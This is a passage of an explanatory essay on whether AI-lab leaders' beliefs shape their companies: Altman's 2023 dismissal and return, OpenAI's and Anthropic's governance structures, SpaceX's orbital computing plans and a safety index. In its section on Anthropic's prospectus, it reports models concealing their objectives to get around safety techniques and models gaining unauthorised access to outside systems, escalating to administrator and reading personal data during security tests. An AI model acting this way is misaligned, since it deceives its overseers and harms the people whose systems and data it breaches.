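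Evidence from people outside the old board also contradicts the ideological story. Emmett Shear, whom the board appointed interim chief executive that Sunday, had publicly favoured slowing AI down. He wrote that he had checked the board's reasons before taking the job, and that it had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. WilmerHale also found that Altman's conduct had not required the board to dismiss him. OpenAI's new directors commissioned the investigation and did not publish the full report, so it is not an independent verdict, but its account of the motive agrees with Toner's.

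Whether Altman lied is less certain. Sutskever relied heavily on Murati and did not speak to most of the people he named. One allegation was that Altman had misrepresented whether GPT-4 Turbo needed OpenAI's internal safety review. Sutskever testified that he had thought he knew the facts but later realised he did not, and that he had learned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Altman denied being dishonest. When Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, he answered "I believe so", according to Bloomberg.

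A complaint about candour can also depend on a belief about AI. David Schizer, a former law school dean whom Musk's lawyers paid as an expert witness, assumed their account of the GPT-4 Turbo episode was true. He testified that the board could not accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe, because safety was central to OpenAI's mission. McCauley said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher. Directors who thought they were supervising an ordinary software company might have kept a difficult chief executive whose product had won 100 million weekly users in a year. The independent directors also owned no shares in OpenAI, so they would lose no money if its value fell.

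The OpenAI directors' beliefs about humanity's future probably made them less willing to tolerate Altman, but the evidence does not show that they dismissed him because he wanted to build AI faster. He may have had accelerationist sympathies, but none of the directors who testified gave these as the reason for his dismissal.

### Why Altman came back

The board had nearly complete legal power over OpenAI, but its removal of Altman lasted less than five days. Sutskever had not expected the staff to feel strongly either way. By Monday, most of them had signed a letter threatening to resign unless the directors reinstated Altman and Brockman and stepped down. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Sutskever.

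Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave credible. It announced early on Monday that it was hiring Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group, and the letter said Microsoft had promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Microsoft's technology chief publicly offered to match their pay. Without an employer ready to hire them all, hundreds of people would have had to look for jobs at the same time, and many might have stayed.

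The employees also had a financial reason to prefer Altman's return to OpenAI over taking jobs at Microsoft. Investors led by Thrive Capital were preparing to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Employees with shares could expect to sell at least some of them soon if the deal went ahead, but the shares might be worth nothing if OpenAI collapsed. The directors had given the staff little evidence to justify taking that risk. McCauley testified that she and other directors had heard that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them about "an evil coup".

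Employees may have had reasons besides money to sign. Some admired Altman, some were angry at a decision nobody had explained, and refusing must have been awkward when nearly everybody else was signing. According to trial coverage reposted by Sarkari Forms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, said she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

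Campbell's reasoning also applied to the directors. If they refused to give way, they would control an almost empty company, while its former staff built similar models for Microsoft, where no nonprofit board could dismiss anyone. By the directors' own standards, this might have been worse than reinstating Altman.

Toner took the most uncompromising position. OpenAI's executives told the board that losing Altman would destroy the company, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. According to Sutskever, she answered that destroying the company would be consistent with the mission. The employees' letter quoted a similar remark, so the account does not depend only on his memory two years later. Someone who considers a company a danger to humanity could reasonably prefer that it close. Sutskever testified that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but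 that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The argument also weakened once Microsoft made its offer, because closing OpenAI would no longer have stopped the work.

Sutskever said he had changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. He denied worrying about his shares, although his lawyer would not let him say what they were worth. Altman was back in his job by Wednesday. Toner and McCauley left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary, joined. Campbell was concerned that the new directors had less experience with safety than the people they replaced.

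The staff's shares and Microsoft's offer both added to the pressure on the directors. Employees without shares would have had less to lose from a long dispute, and the directors might have waited for people to calm down if Microsoft had not made its offer. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had to disprove the complaint about Altman's honesty, because they only had to make his absence too damaging.

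### Sutskever's new company and later resignations

Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and announced Safe Superintelligence a month later with the investor Daniel Gross and the researcher Daniel Levy. They wrote that a safe superintelligence would be their only goal and product, and that they would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, though it had no product to sell. A founder could therefore raise a great deal of money while putting off commercial products, at least if he was one of the most famous researchers in the field.

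In his deposition, Sutskever said he had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, and that the new company's purpose was to do a new and different kind of research. He did not say he had left because of safety, and he did not blame Altman. But witnesses usually say as little as they can in depositions, and Sutskever still owned shares in OpenAI, which he thought was probably paying his lawyers.

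He said more about his beliefs in a November 2025 interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. He suggested that it may be easier to build an AI that cares about all sentient life than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will itself be sentient. He expected AIs eventually to make up most sentient beings, and doubted that human control was necessarily the best standard for judging such a future. These remarks are closer to a cosmic value ideology than anything the directors are known to have said about Altman's dismissal. But Sutskever made them more than a year after founding the company, so they are weak evidence of why he founded it.

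He had also become more pessimistic about who would control AGI. In 2017 he had warned Musk against creating an AGI dictatorship. In his deposition he said the person in charge would most likely be someone very good at using power, and that choosing that person would be like choosing between politicians. He thought it would be very hard, though not impossible, for a saint to get the job.

Other people left the labs over safety without starting companies. Campbell quit OpenAI at the end of 2024, when it dissolved her team, which worked on preparing for AGI. She could have looked for another post there but saw none that would let her continue the work. About half the team also left. The team had worried especially about a small number of companies gaining control of powerful AI, the same fear that had led Altman and Musk to found OpenAI. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September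 2026, is the clearest recent case of someone leaving a lab while warning publicly of extinction, though he wrote about people dying by 2030 rather than about the distant future.

Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind in 2026, and the reasons he gives concern how governments treat people alive now, which has even less to do with the far future. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he learned Google was selling cloud services to Department of Homeland Security agencies after the department's officers had killed at least two people that January. He campaigned to end those sales, then tried to stop Google from signing a military AI deal that would not rule out autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He failed. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* points out that Hassabis had sold DeepMind to Google on condition that it would not make this kind of deal.

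In these cases, convictions about AI led people to leave a lab or try to dismiss its chief executive, but they seldom changed a lab's policy when its owners or staff opposed the change. Google owned DeepMind and ended the talks. The OpenAI directors had the legal right to choose the chief executive, but they could not keep the company together without its employees. Amodei's group had to leave OpenAI to get its way, but it did better than the others because its members were among the few people who could build leading models and they found investors willing to fund their approach.

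The same thing would probably have happened to people with other goals. OpenAI directors who wanted higher profits might also have been out within a week if their plan had threatened the value of the staff's shares. The outcomes are therefore better evidence of who has power in an AI company than of whether the believers were sincere. Public disputes are also a biased sample, because a researcher who persuades a manager to postpone a release has no reason to resign, and outsiders may never hear about it unless someone sues. Believers may have won more often in private than these three disputes suggest.

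Anthropic may now face a similar problem. In late November 2026, Fortune's *Anthropic* page carried a headline about a "culture clash" there between effective altruists and "IPO hopefuls", and an acrimonious break with the AI safety movement that had helped to create the company. Anthropic's employees now own shares with a public price, so they can work out what a delay or a change of leadership would cost them. OpenAI's employees made a similar calculation in 2023, but many at Anthropic have pledged part of their shares to charity, and some may accept a lower share price for the sake of safety.

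## Missions and control rights in company documents

OpenAI's directors could dismiss Sam Altman in 2023 because OpenAI had given its nonprofit board legal control of the business. A charter, a contract or the terms attached to a share can give people that kind of power, which an essay cannot. A company may also have to compensate investors if it misleads them in its prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares to the public.

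Executives therefore have more reason to be truthful in these documents than in their blog posts. But lawyers write much of a prospectus to protect the company, so they list almost any danger a shareholder might later complain about. Grand statements of purpose carry little legal risk, because American courts seldom treat them as promises. Regulators don't vouch for a prospectus. How much we can learn about a company from a clause depends largely on who could sue, or win a vote, if the company ignored it.

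### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, two months after Musk left the board. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

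Commercial motives do not easily explain this clause, since businesses do not usually promise to help a competitor that is about to win the whole market. The promise makes sense for someone who thinks a carelessly built AGI could end humanity and who cares more about how AGI is built than about who builds it. However, the promise required no sacrifice in 2018, when AGI looked distant, and it probably helped a nonprofit recruit researchers who could have earned more at Google.

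OpenAI appears never to have invoked the promise. It came closest in November 2023, when the directors who had just dismissed Altman discussed letting Anthropic's leaders take over. But they seem to have been looking for someone to run OpenAI, rather than conceding that Anthropic was about to build AGI. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that his "country of geniuses" might be only one or two years away. If OpenAI had believed him and considered Anthropic a careful company, the typical trigger would have been nearly met.

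OpenAI could have replied that it expected to build AGI first, that it doubted the forecast or that Anthropic did not share its values. OpenAI alone decides each of these points, and Anthropic has no right to demand its help. The clause is also hard to apply when several companies are close together, because assisting one of them would not end the race among the others. Altman and Brockman's November 2026 proposal for limits on superintelligence addresses the same fear of a race, but under it OpenAI would only have to do what its competitors also had to do.

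### The profit cap and the 2025 restructuring

In 2019 OpenAI needed more money than donors would give, so it created a company, controlled by the nonprofit, that could pay investors only a limited profit. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything beyond that. OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody could know what role money would play in a world with AGI.

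Very few investments return 100 times their cost, so an investor who hoped that OpenAI would become another successful software company gave up almost nothing by accepting the cap. Only an investor who expected AGI to earn far more than any company ever had would have seen the cap as a large sacrifice. The cap is therefore reasonable evidence that its designers took AGI seriously, but weaker evidence that they gave up money for their beliefs, because investors with ordinary ambitions had little reason to refuse it.

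OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned the company into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. In May, Altman had said that capped profits made sense when there might be one dominant AGI effort, but not when there were many good AGI companies. He also had a commercial reason to hurry, because SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, could cut its investment by billions of dollars if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of the year.

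The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new company. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and staff and other investors held the rest. The Foundation had exchanged its claim on all value above the caps for about a quarter of the total value. Suppose, as a hypothetical figure, that the caps had entitled everyone else to the first $1 trillion. If OpenAI ended up worth $500 billion, the nonprofit would have got nothing under the old arrangement and would get $130 billion under the new one. At $10 trillion, it would have got $9 trillion and would now get $2.6 trillion. The new arrangement gives the nonprofit more if OpenAI is worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and less if it is worth more than that.

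So the exchange favoured the nonprofit if OpenAI became a very large company without building AGI, and the investors if it built the AGI described in its Charter. The nonprofit also received a right to more shares if the price rose more than tenfold over 15 years, which would give back part of what it lost. Still, directors who were confident that AGI was coming agreed to give up much of what the nonprofit stood to gain from it. They may have had little choice if the alternative was to lose the investors.

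The restructuring preserved the nonprofit's control. The Foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them, and the nonprofit's safety committee can stop the release of a model. On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. The attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities in those states, secured these terms before agreeing not to oppose the plan. Unlike most corporate missions, these clauses have an enforcer outside the company who does not need to own shares in it.

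The Foundation's control rights still have weaknesses. When the restructuring took effect, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the Foundation and the company, so the Foundation's directors would in most cases have to overrule themselves. The terms may also change. One expert interviewed by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement because its structure was holding down the share price. And the board had just as much legal power to choose the chief executive in November 2023, when it fired Sam Altman but reinstated him less than five days later.

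### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic's founders created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to fill the role of OpenAI's nonprofit, since Anthropic has never been a charity. The trust is a body of five people with no financial interest in the company, and its power to choose directors was to grow until it chose most of the board. The lawyers who drafted the arrangement write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that the founders believe AI may soon become immensely powerful. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic likewise presents the trust as a response to the challenges and opportunities of transformative AI.

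When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it added a second special power, this time for its founders. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes the five resulting kinds of share.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
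| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% on most matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes most of the directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |

The trust and the founders vote on different things, so their powers do not add up to more than 100 per cent. Control of the company works roughly like this:

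1. The trustees use their single Class T share to elect a majority of the board.
2. The founders use their single Class F share to elect the other directors and decide nearly everything else that goes to a shareholder vote.
3. The board appoints and supervises the chief executive.
4. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, the directors may weigh humanity's interests against shareholders' profits when they decide.

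Issuing more shares does not dilute the founders' 50.1 per cent, although they own only about a tenth of the company. Each of the seven has an equal say in how the Class F share votes. If most of them cannot agree, the share follows the split among Class A votes, so ordinary shareholders could decide a question only when the founders are divided. The Class F share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in their joint company for 90 days, while the trust's share has no end date.

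According to Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, the filing denies the trustees any authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and replace directors, and the company must tell them about some of its plans in advance. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post based on the certificate of incorporation in force that October, gives the example of transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

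The trust's majority can also disappear in practice. Before the share sale, it was entitled to choose four of Anthropic's seven directors, but loops found that one of the four seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so for several months Dario Amodei, the chief executive, could have broken a tie against the trust's directors. Nobody had taken the trust's majority away, since only the trust could fill the empty seat. The prospectus leaves the same gap, because Anthropic promises the trust a majority of the "authorized" members of the board, which may not be a majority of the sitting members.

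Suppose that the trust has filled all its seats, and its directors want to hold back a finished model that the founders want to release. The trust's directors can outvote the others, and the founders cannot use their 50.1 per cent to remove them, because only the trust can do that. A shareholder who sued over lost profits would probably fail. But Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. OpenAI's staff had to threaten to resign to defeat their board. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's staff could do so by voting, and the result would affect the value of their own shares.

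If the founders want to hold the model back and the public shareholders want to sell it, the shareholders cannot outvote united founders or elect any directors, and the trust has no financial reason to side with them. The structure therefore protects cautious founders from impatient shareholders very well, but it gives everyone else less protection if the founders are impatient.

Critics had raised a similar worry years before the listing. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the trust exists to act against people with enormous financial incentives, which is difficult even if nobody has deliberately weakened its legal documents. In June 2026 Fortune reported that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust. Outsiders could not easily check how, because the trust agreement was still secret on 7 October,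 as was a voting agreement that might specify whom the trustees must appoint.

The kind of person chosen as a trustee has changed too. The first five, named in 2023, included Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, and Zach Robinson, who went on to run the Centre for Effective Altruism. In October 2026 the trust had four members: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health charity and once helped manage the charity evaluator GiveWell; Richard Fontaine of a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. These trustees may supervise a company worth more than a trillion dollars better than safety researchers would, but they are less likely to have joined because of a view about humanity's long-term future.

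The founders' special share is weaker evidence of belief than the trust's. Founders like to keep control whatever they believe, and Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of share. The trust is much rarer, and the founders gave up a majority of the board to create it, which is hard to explain by a wish for profit or power.

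Giving investors almost no say does not seem to have cost Anthropic much money. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, repeats the governance terms of 26 October on its cover and gives an expected price of $70 to $78 a share. The shares sold for $83, so investors were evidently willing to pay more than the company had expected. They might have paid even more for a company without a trust, but nobody can observe that price.

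### Extinction as a risk factor

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The company gives about 94 of roughly 300 pages to risks of all kinds. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counts 69,800 words on these risks, more than four times as many as Meta used, and calls Anthropic the first company in modern history to go to such extremes in a share sale.

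Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it less able to measure how well aligned they are. It discloses that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. One of them used a password it had discovered to become an administrator, collected more credentials and read someone's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals of their own. It also doubts that the whole insurance industry could cover the harm from a catastrophic accident.

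These warnings are hard to dismiss as marketing, because few investors would value a company more highly for making a product that might kill them. But a careful lawyer would have advised including them anyway. Amodei had publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 per cent, so leaving the danger out of the prospectus would have risked lawsuits if anything went badly wrong. The warnings mostly repeat beliefs that Anthropic's leaders had already expressed, so they add little evidence that the leaders hold those beliefs. The admissions about particular models are more informative, because investors could not have learned everything in them from Amodei's essays.

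A company can warn of extinction without promising to act to prevent it. In its filing, Anthropic concedes that its models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures, and that its success depends on having the best models. Mowshowitz interprets the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down alone. Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but it wants the rest of its plan for pacing AI development to apply across the industry. However, it did postpone training its next model a month after the filing. Mowshowitz also concludes that Anthropic's core business plan is to "close the loop" by having AI improve AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails.

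Anthropic states that its models already write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly do its research, including its research on safety. It warns that a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into the training of its successors. The company therefore presents using models to develop new models as both necessary for its survival and a way it could lose control of them. Someone who thinks careful labs must stay ahead of careless ones can sincerely hold both views, as can an executive who wants to win and whose lawyers have said to disclose the danger.

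The disclosures about this process changed within two weeks. Anthropic's safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company added on 2 November that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. In a further amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones. Anthropic wrote the policy and can rewrite it, so the policy is not binding on its own. But once the company had described the policy to investors, staying silent about the threshold might have misled them, so it had a legal reason to disclose promptly that it had met it.

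Anthropic's contracts for computing power probably restrict its choices more than its mission does. By 2 November it had commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Its revenue in the third quarter was just under $17 billion. At that rate, paying for the commitments would take all of its revenue for more than 13 years. Mills notes that failing to meet certain obligations could put the company in default on others and threaten its access to computers.

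The suppliers can enforce these clauses in court and know exactly how much Anthropic owes them, while its obligations to humanity are harder to define. Anthropic would still owe the payments during a long pause in development, so the contracts make it more expensive for the company to act on its belief that a pause might be necessary.

### How far public benefit restrains profit

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of responsibly building and maintaining advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Legal experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) think this leaves the company wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting anyone. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, says the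 real test will come when public benefit becomes costly.

Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Musk's offer to buy Twitter to illustrate what public benefit corporation status can do. Even if Twitter's directors had distrusted Musk, they would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, because he offered far more than their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered things besides the price, so the status allows them to turn down money if they want to. It adds less protection against a takeover at Anthropic than it would have at Twitter, because nobody can buy enough Anthropic shares to outvote the founders.

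Delaware law, under which Anthropic is incorporated, requires directors to balance profit against the company's public benefit and the interests of people it affects, but this duty does little to restrain directors who favour profit. They satisfy it if they are informed, have no personal interest in the outcome and reach a decision that some person of sound judgement could approve. People harmed by an AI model cannot sue to enforce the duty. That right is limited to shareholders who own at least 2 per cent of the company or, if it is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth at least $2 million.

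Anthropic's listing therefore made the duty easier to enforce. Two per cent of the company was worth about $28 billion at the listing price, while $2 million would buy about 24,000 shares. A foundation that worries about extinction could now afford to sue the directors. It would still have to show that no sensible person could have approved what they did, and the founders' beliefs would make this very hard. If the directors sincerely think that humanity is safer with Anthropic in the lead, almost any profitable decision that keeps it there also counts as a public benefit.

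Kreps thinks many people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe that their work is good for humanity. Critics of Anthropic's structure sometimes assume that its leaders will one day have to choose between mission and profit and will choose profit, but leaders who hold this belief may make that choice without noticing. The other listed public benefit corporations offer little guidance because they are far smaller. They include Warby Parker, which sells glasses, and the insurer Lemonade. Anthropic's chief executive, unlike theirs, thinks the company's product might end the world.

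### SpaceX and the "sentient sun"

Of all these documents, those from Musk's companies use the most openly cosmic language. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, Musk told staff in a memo that the next stage of their mission was "scaling to make a sentient sun to understand the Universe". He proposed launching a million satellites to serve as data centres, as a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization". The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, whose ideas resemble those of the cosmists. He ranked civilisations by the energy they use, and one of the second type captures the whole output of its star. When SpaceX offered its shares to the public four months after the takeover, its stated mission included the aim to "extend the light of consciousness to the stars".

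This is almost pure cosmism, and Musk has long expressed parts of it. His wish to settle Mars is older than OpenAI, and he reportedly told Larry Page that human consciousness was a flicker of light worth protecting. The belief clearly came before the merger, but it is harder to find any part of the orbital computing plan that only the belief would explain.

In the memo, Musk calculated that launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, with 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne, would add 100 gigawatts of capacity annually. At 200 tonnes a flight, that would take 5,000 launches a year, or nearly 14 a day. A Kardashev II civilisation would use the Sun's entire output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts. If SpaceX added 100 gigawatts every year for a million years, it would be using less than a billionth of that. The ambition to become such a civilisation is so far beyond the plan that it cannot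 determine whether SpaceX should build a thousand satellites this decade or a million.

Musk gave a more ordinary reason in the same memo. He argued that Earth could not supply the huge amounts of electricity and cooling that AI data centres need without hardship to communities and the environment. Satellites in the right orbit have sunlight almost all the time, and their operators need no permission from a local power company. He predicted that within two to three years, space would be the cheapest place to run AI.

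Google, a company without Musk's beliefs, had already announced its own research into solar-powered data centres in orbit, Project Suncatcher, in November 2025. Page no longer runs Google, and the company did not present the project as a duty to spread consciousness. Power shortages are evidently enough to interest a large technology company in the idea. They do not fully explain why Musk promised so much so soon, but his ownership of the rockets may also be part of the reason.

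The merger also made financial sense. xAI made an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* reports an operating loss of $2.6 billion for the combined company that year, so the rest of SpaceX would have made an operating profit of about $3.8 billion. Most of the money came from Starlink, the satellite internet service. The merger gave xAI access to Starlink's income when it needed to build data centres faster than its own revenue could pay for them.

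Starlink's income was not enough to cover SpaceX's investments either. In the first quarter of 2026 SpaceX took in $1 billion from its operations and spent $16.7 billion on investments. The share sale that June raised $75 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). That would pay for just over a year of investment at the first-quarter rate. Orbital computing gave investors a reason to value a rocket company, an internet provider and a loss-making AI lab as a single business with unlimited room to grow. Musk would have had an incentive to promote orbital computing in 2026 even if he had never cared about Mars.

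SpaceX was more careful in its legally required disclosures, where it warned investors that computing in orbit was unproven and listed delays to Starship, the giant rocket it is still developing, among the main risks to the whole plan. Investors who lost money on orbital data centres would therefore have trouble claiming that SpaceX had guaranteed success. The warnings do not show that Musk was insincere in the memo, since people often believe in projects that their lawyers consider speculative.

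No one can enforce the mission. SpaceX is an ordinary Texas corporation, and after the share sale Musk was to hold about 83.6 per cent of its votes, enough to choose the entire board. He had once accepted a slightly stronger obligation at xAI, which he founded in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation with a duty to consider society and the environment. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up this status by May 2024, about three months after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning its own public purpose. A benefit corporation's duties are light, so giving them up cannot have saved xAI much money, but it suggests that Musk put little value on legal duties to the public in a company he controlled.

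### Musk's reward for settling Mars

One SpaceX document does tie pay to a cosmic goal. Musk can receive a promised award of shares in full only if the company reaches a value of $7.5 trillion and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. The Mars condition is harder to explain commercially than the mission statement, because a board that cared only about profit would have required only the $7.5 trillion valuation. It gives Musk, as chief executive, a reason to spend the company's money on a colony that may never earn money.

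A less flattering explanation is that the condition makes the award very cheap for shareholders. Nobody has yet set foot on Mars, so they can expect to keep the shares for decades, and perhaps for ever, while the company gets the publicity.

The award is also a small incentive compared with the shares Musk already has. At the expected price of $135, the 6.07 billion shares listed for him in the prospectus were worth about $819 billion, and SpaceX was worth roughly $1.7 trillion. If the company's value rose to $7.5 trillion, those shares would be worth well over $3 trillion, whether or not anyone lived on Mars. If he builds the colony, it will probably be because he already wanted to.

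The award entitles Musk to the shares if he succeeds, but it does not oblige him to try. Shareholders cannot sue him for not trying to settle Mars. If SpaceX became worth $7.5 trillion without a settlement there, its directors could consider dropping the Mars condition, and Musk has enough votes to replace any director who objected.

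## Safety spending and decisions to slow down

Safety work costs an AI lab money now because it uses engineers and chips that could have gone into a better product, whereas promising Musk shares for settling Mars costs SpaceX almost nothing today. If fear for humanity's future affects how labs behave, leaders who have that fear should spend more on safety than other leaders do and sometimes hold back a model they could have sold.

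Spending is hard to compare because no accounting standard specifies what counts as safety work. Anthropic began moving about 150 product engineers to security in April 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). By November it had also moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). Some of these people guard the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copied the weights would have the model, so this work protects both the public from misuse and Anthropic's most valuable property from competitors.

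OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that monitoring its models takes about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it monitors. One can't work out from this figure what share of OpenAI's total computing goes to safety, or from Anthropic's transfers what share of its staff works on safety. Counting published papers would not help much either, since a lab may not publish its most useful safety work.

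### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares more companies, but it grades their practices rather than their budgets. The institute is the nonprofit that published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. It collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, using 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. It also sent each company a survey, and five answered. Seven experts then graded every company in each domain against an absolute standard, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades. An A is worth 4 points, a C 2 and an F 0.

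| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | What its leader professes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | AI could destroy humanity; little cosmic talk |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | Abundance, with people in control of superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | Abundance and travel to the stars, with international oversight |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | A superintelligent assistant for everyone |
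| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | AGI as a goal, little about the far future |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | Superintelligence as a goal, little about the far future |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | Consciousness should spread to the stars |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | AGI as a goal, little about the far future |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | Talk of AGI is close to religion |

Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI have long warned that AI could destroy humanity. Of the nine companies graded, these four came first, second, third and seventh. If the grades had nothing to do with such warnings, companies from this group would take all of the top three places about once in 21 rankings, so luck is a possible explanation but not the most likely one.

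Other differences between the companies fit the ranking at least as well. The five that answered the survey took the top five places, which would happen by chance once in 126 rankings. Answering gave the reviewers evidence they would otherwise have lacked, and was itself an indicator. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also sell to large businesses that ask about safety, and can afford staff to write long policy documents. Regulation matters too. The institute thinks the grades of the three Chinese companies largely reflect the rules they work under, since none has published a full safety framework. It also notes that several Western companies updated their frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

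The index also partly measures the beliefs whose effects it might help to test. One indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence, and a whole domain covers plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. One of the reviewers, David Krueger, initiated a well-known public statement about the risk of extinction from AI. A company whose leaders share these worries will find it easier to score well, even if it is no more careful with its products. In the domain of current harms, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a C-, just below the C that OpenAI and Google DeepMind got and well above Meta's D-. The institute was still willing to criticize the company of an early donor, Elon Musk. Its index reported no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

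Changes in the ranking between editions are more informative than the ranking itself, because a company's age and nationality stay the same. Between the winter 2025 edition and the summer of 2026, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Neither Zuckerberg nor Musk is known to have changed his mind about humanity's future in those six months. Their companies probably moved for other reasons, such as Meta publishing a more detailed safety framework.

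### Companies without cosmic beliefs

Zuckerberg built a leading lab without professing any interest in humanity's cosmic future. Amazon, which trains its own models but is not in the index, is a less clear example. Its founder, Jeff Bezos, has long looked forward to a trillion people living in the solar system, and he owns a rocket company that he hopes will help make this possible. But he stepped down as Amazon's chief executive in 2021, before most of its spending on AI. His successor, Andy Jassy, has described AI to investors as a once-in-a-lifetime business opportunity, which is consistent with a purely commercial explanation.

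The leading Chinese labs are mostly similar. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told Chinese interviewers in 2023 and 2024 that he wanted to reach AGI mainly out of curiosity, and that China should contribute original research as well as apply other people's. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, told a company conference in 2025 that superintelligence might even make interstellar travel possible. He was speaking to Alibaba's cloud customers, and he listed interstellar travel alongside medicine and new materials. Cosmic language is now common enough for an executive to use it in passing while selling computing power, so it isn't good evidence of a cosmic value ideology.

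Mistral's Arthur Mensch comes closest to rejecting the beliefs outright. He told the New York Times in 2024 that talk of AGI was about creating God, and that as an atheist he did not believe in AGI. Mistral still trains large models. It finished last in the index, and reviewers complained that Mistral's leaders play down the risks.

Like Meta, these companies joined a race that others had started, and they could copy proven methods. Curiosity, national pride or the hope of profit can each be reason enough to join, and the race would probably continue even if every believer resigned.

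### OpenAI's 20 per cent promise

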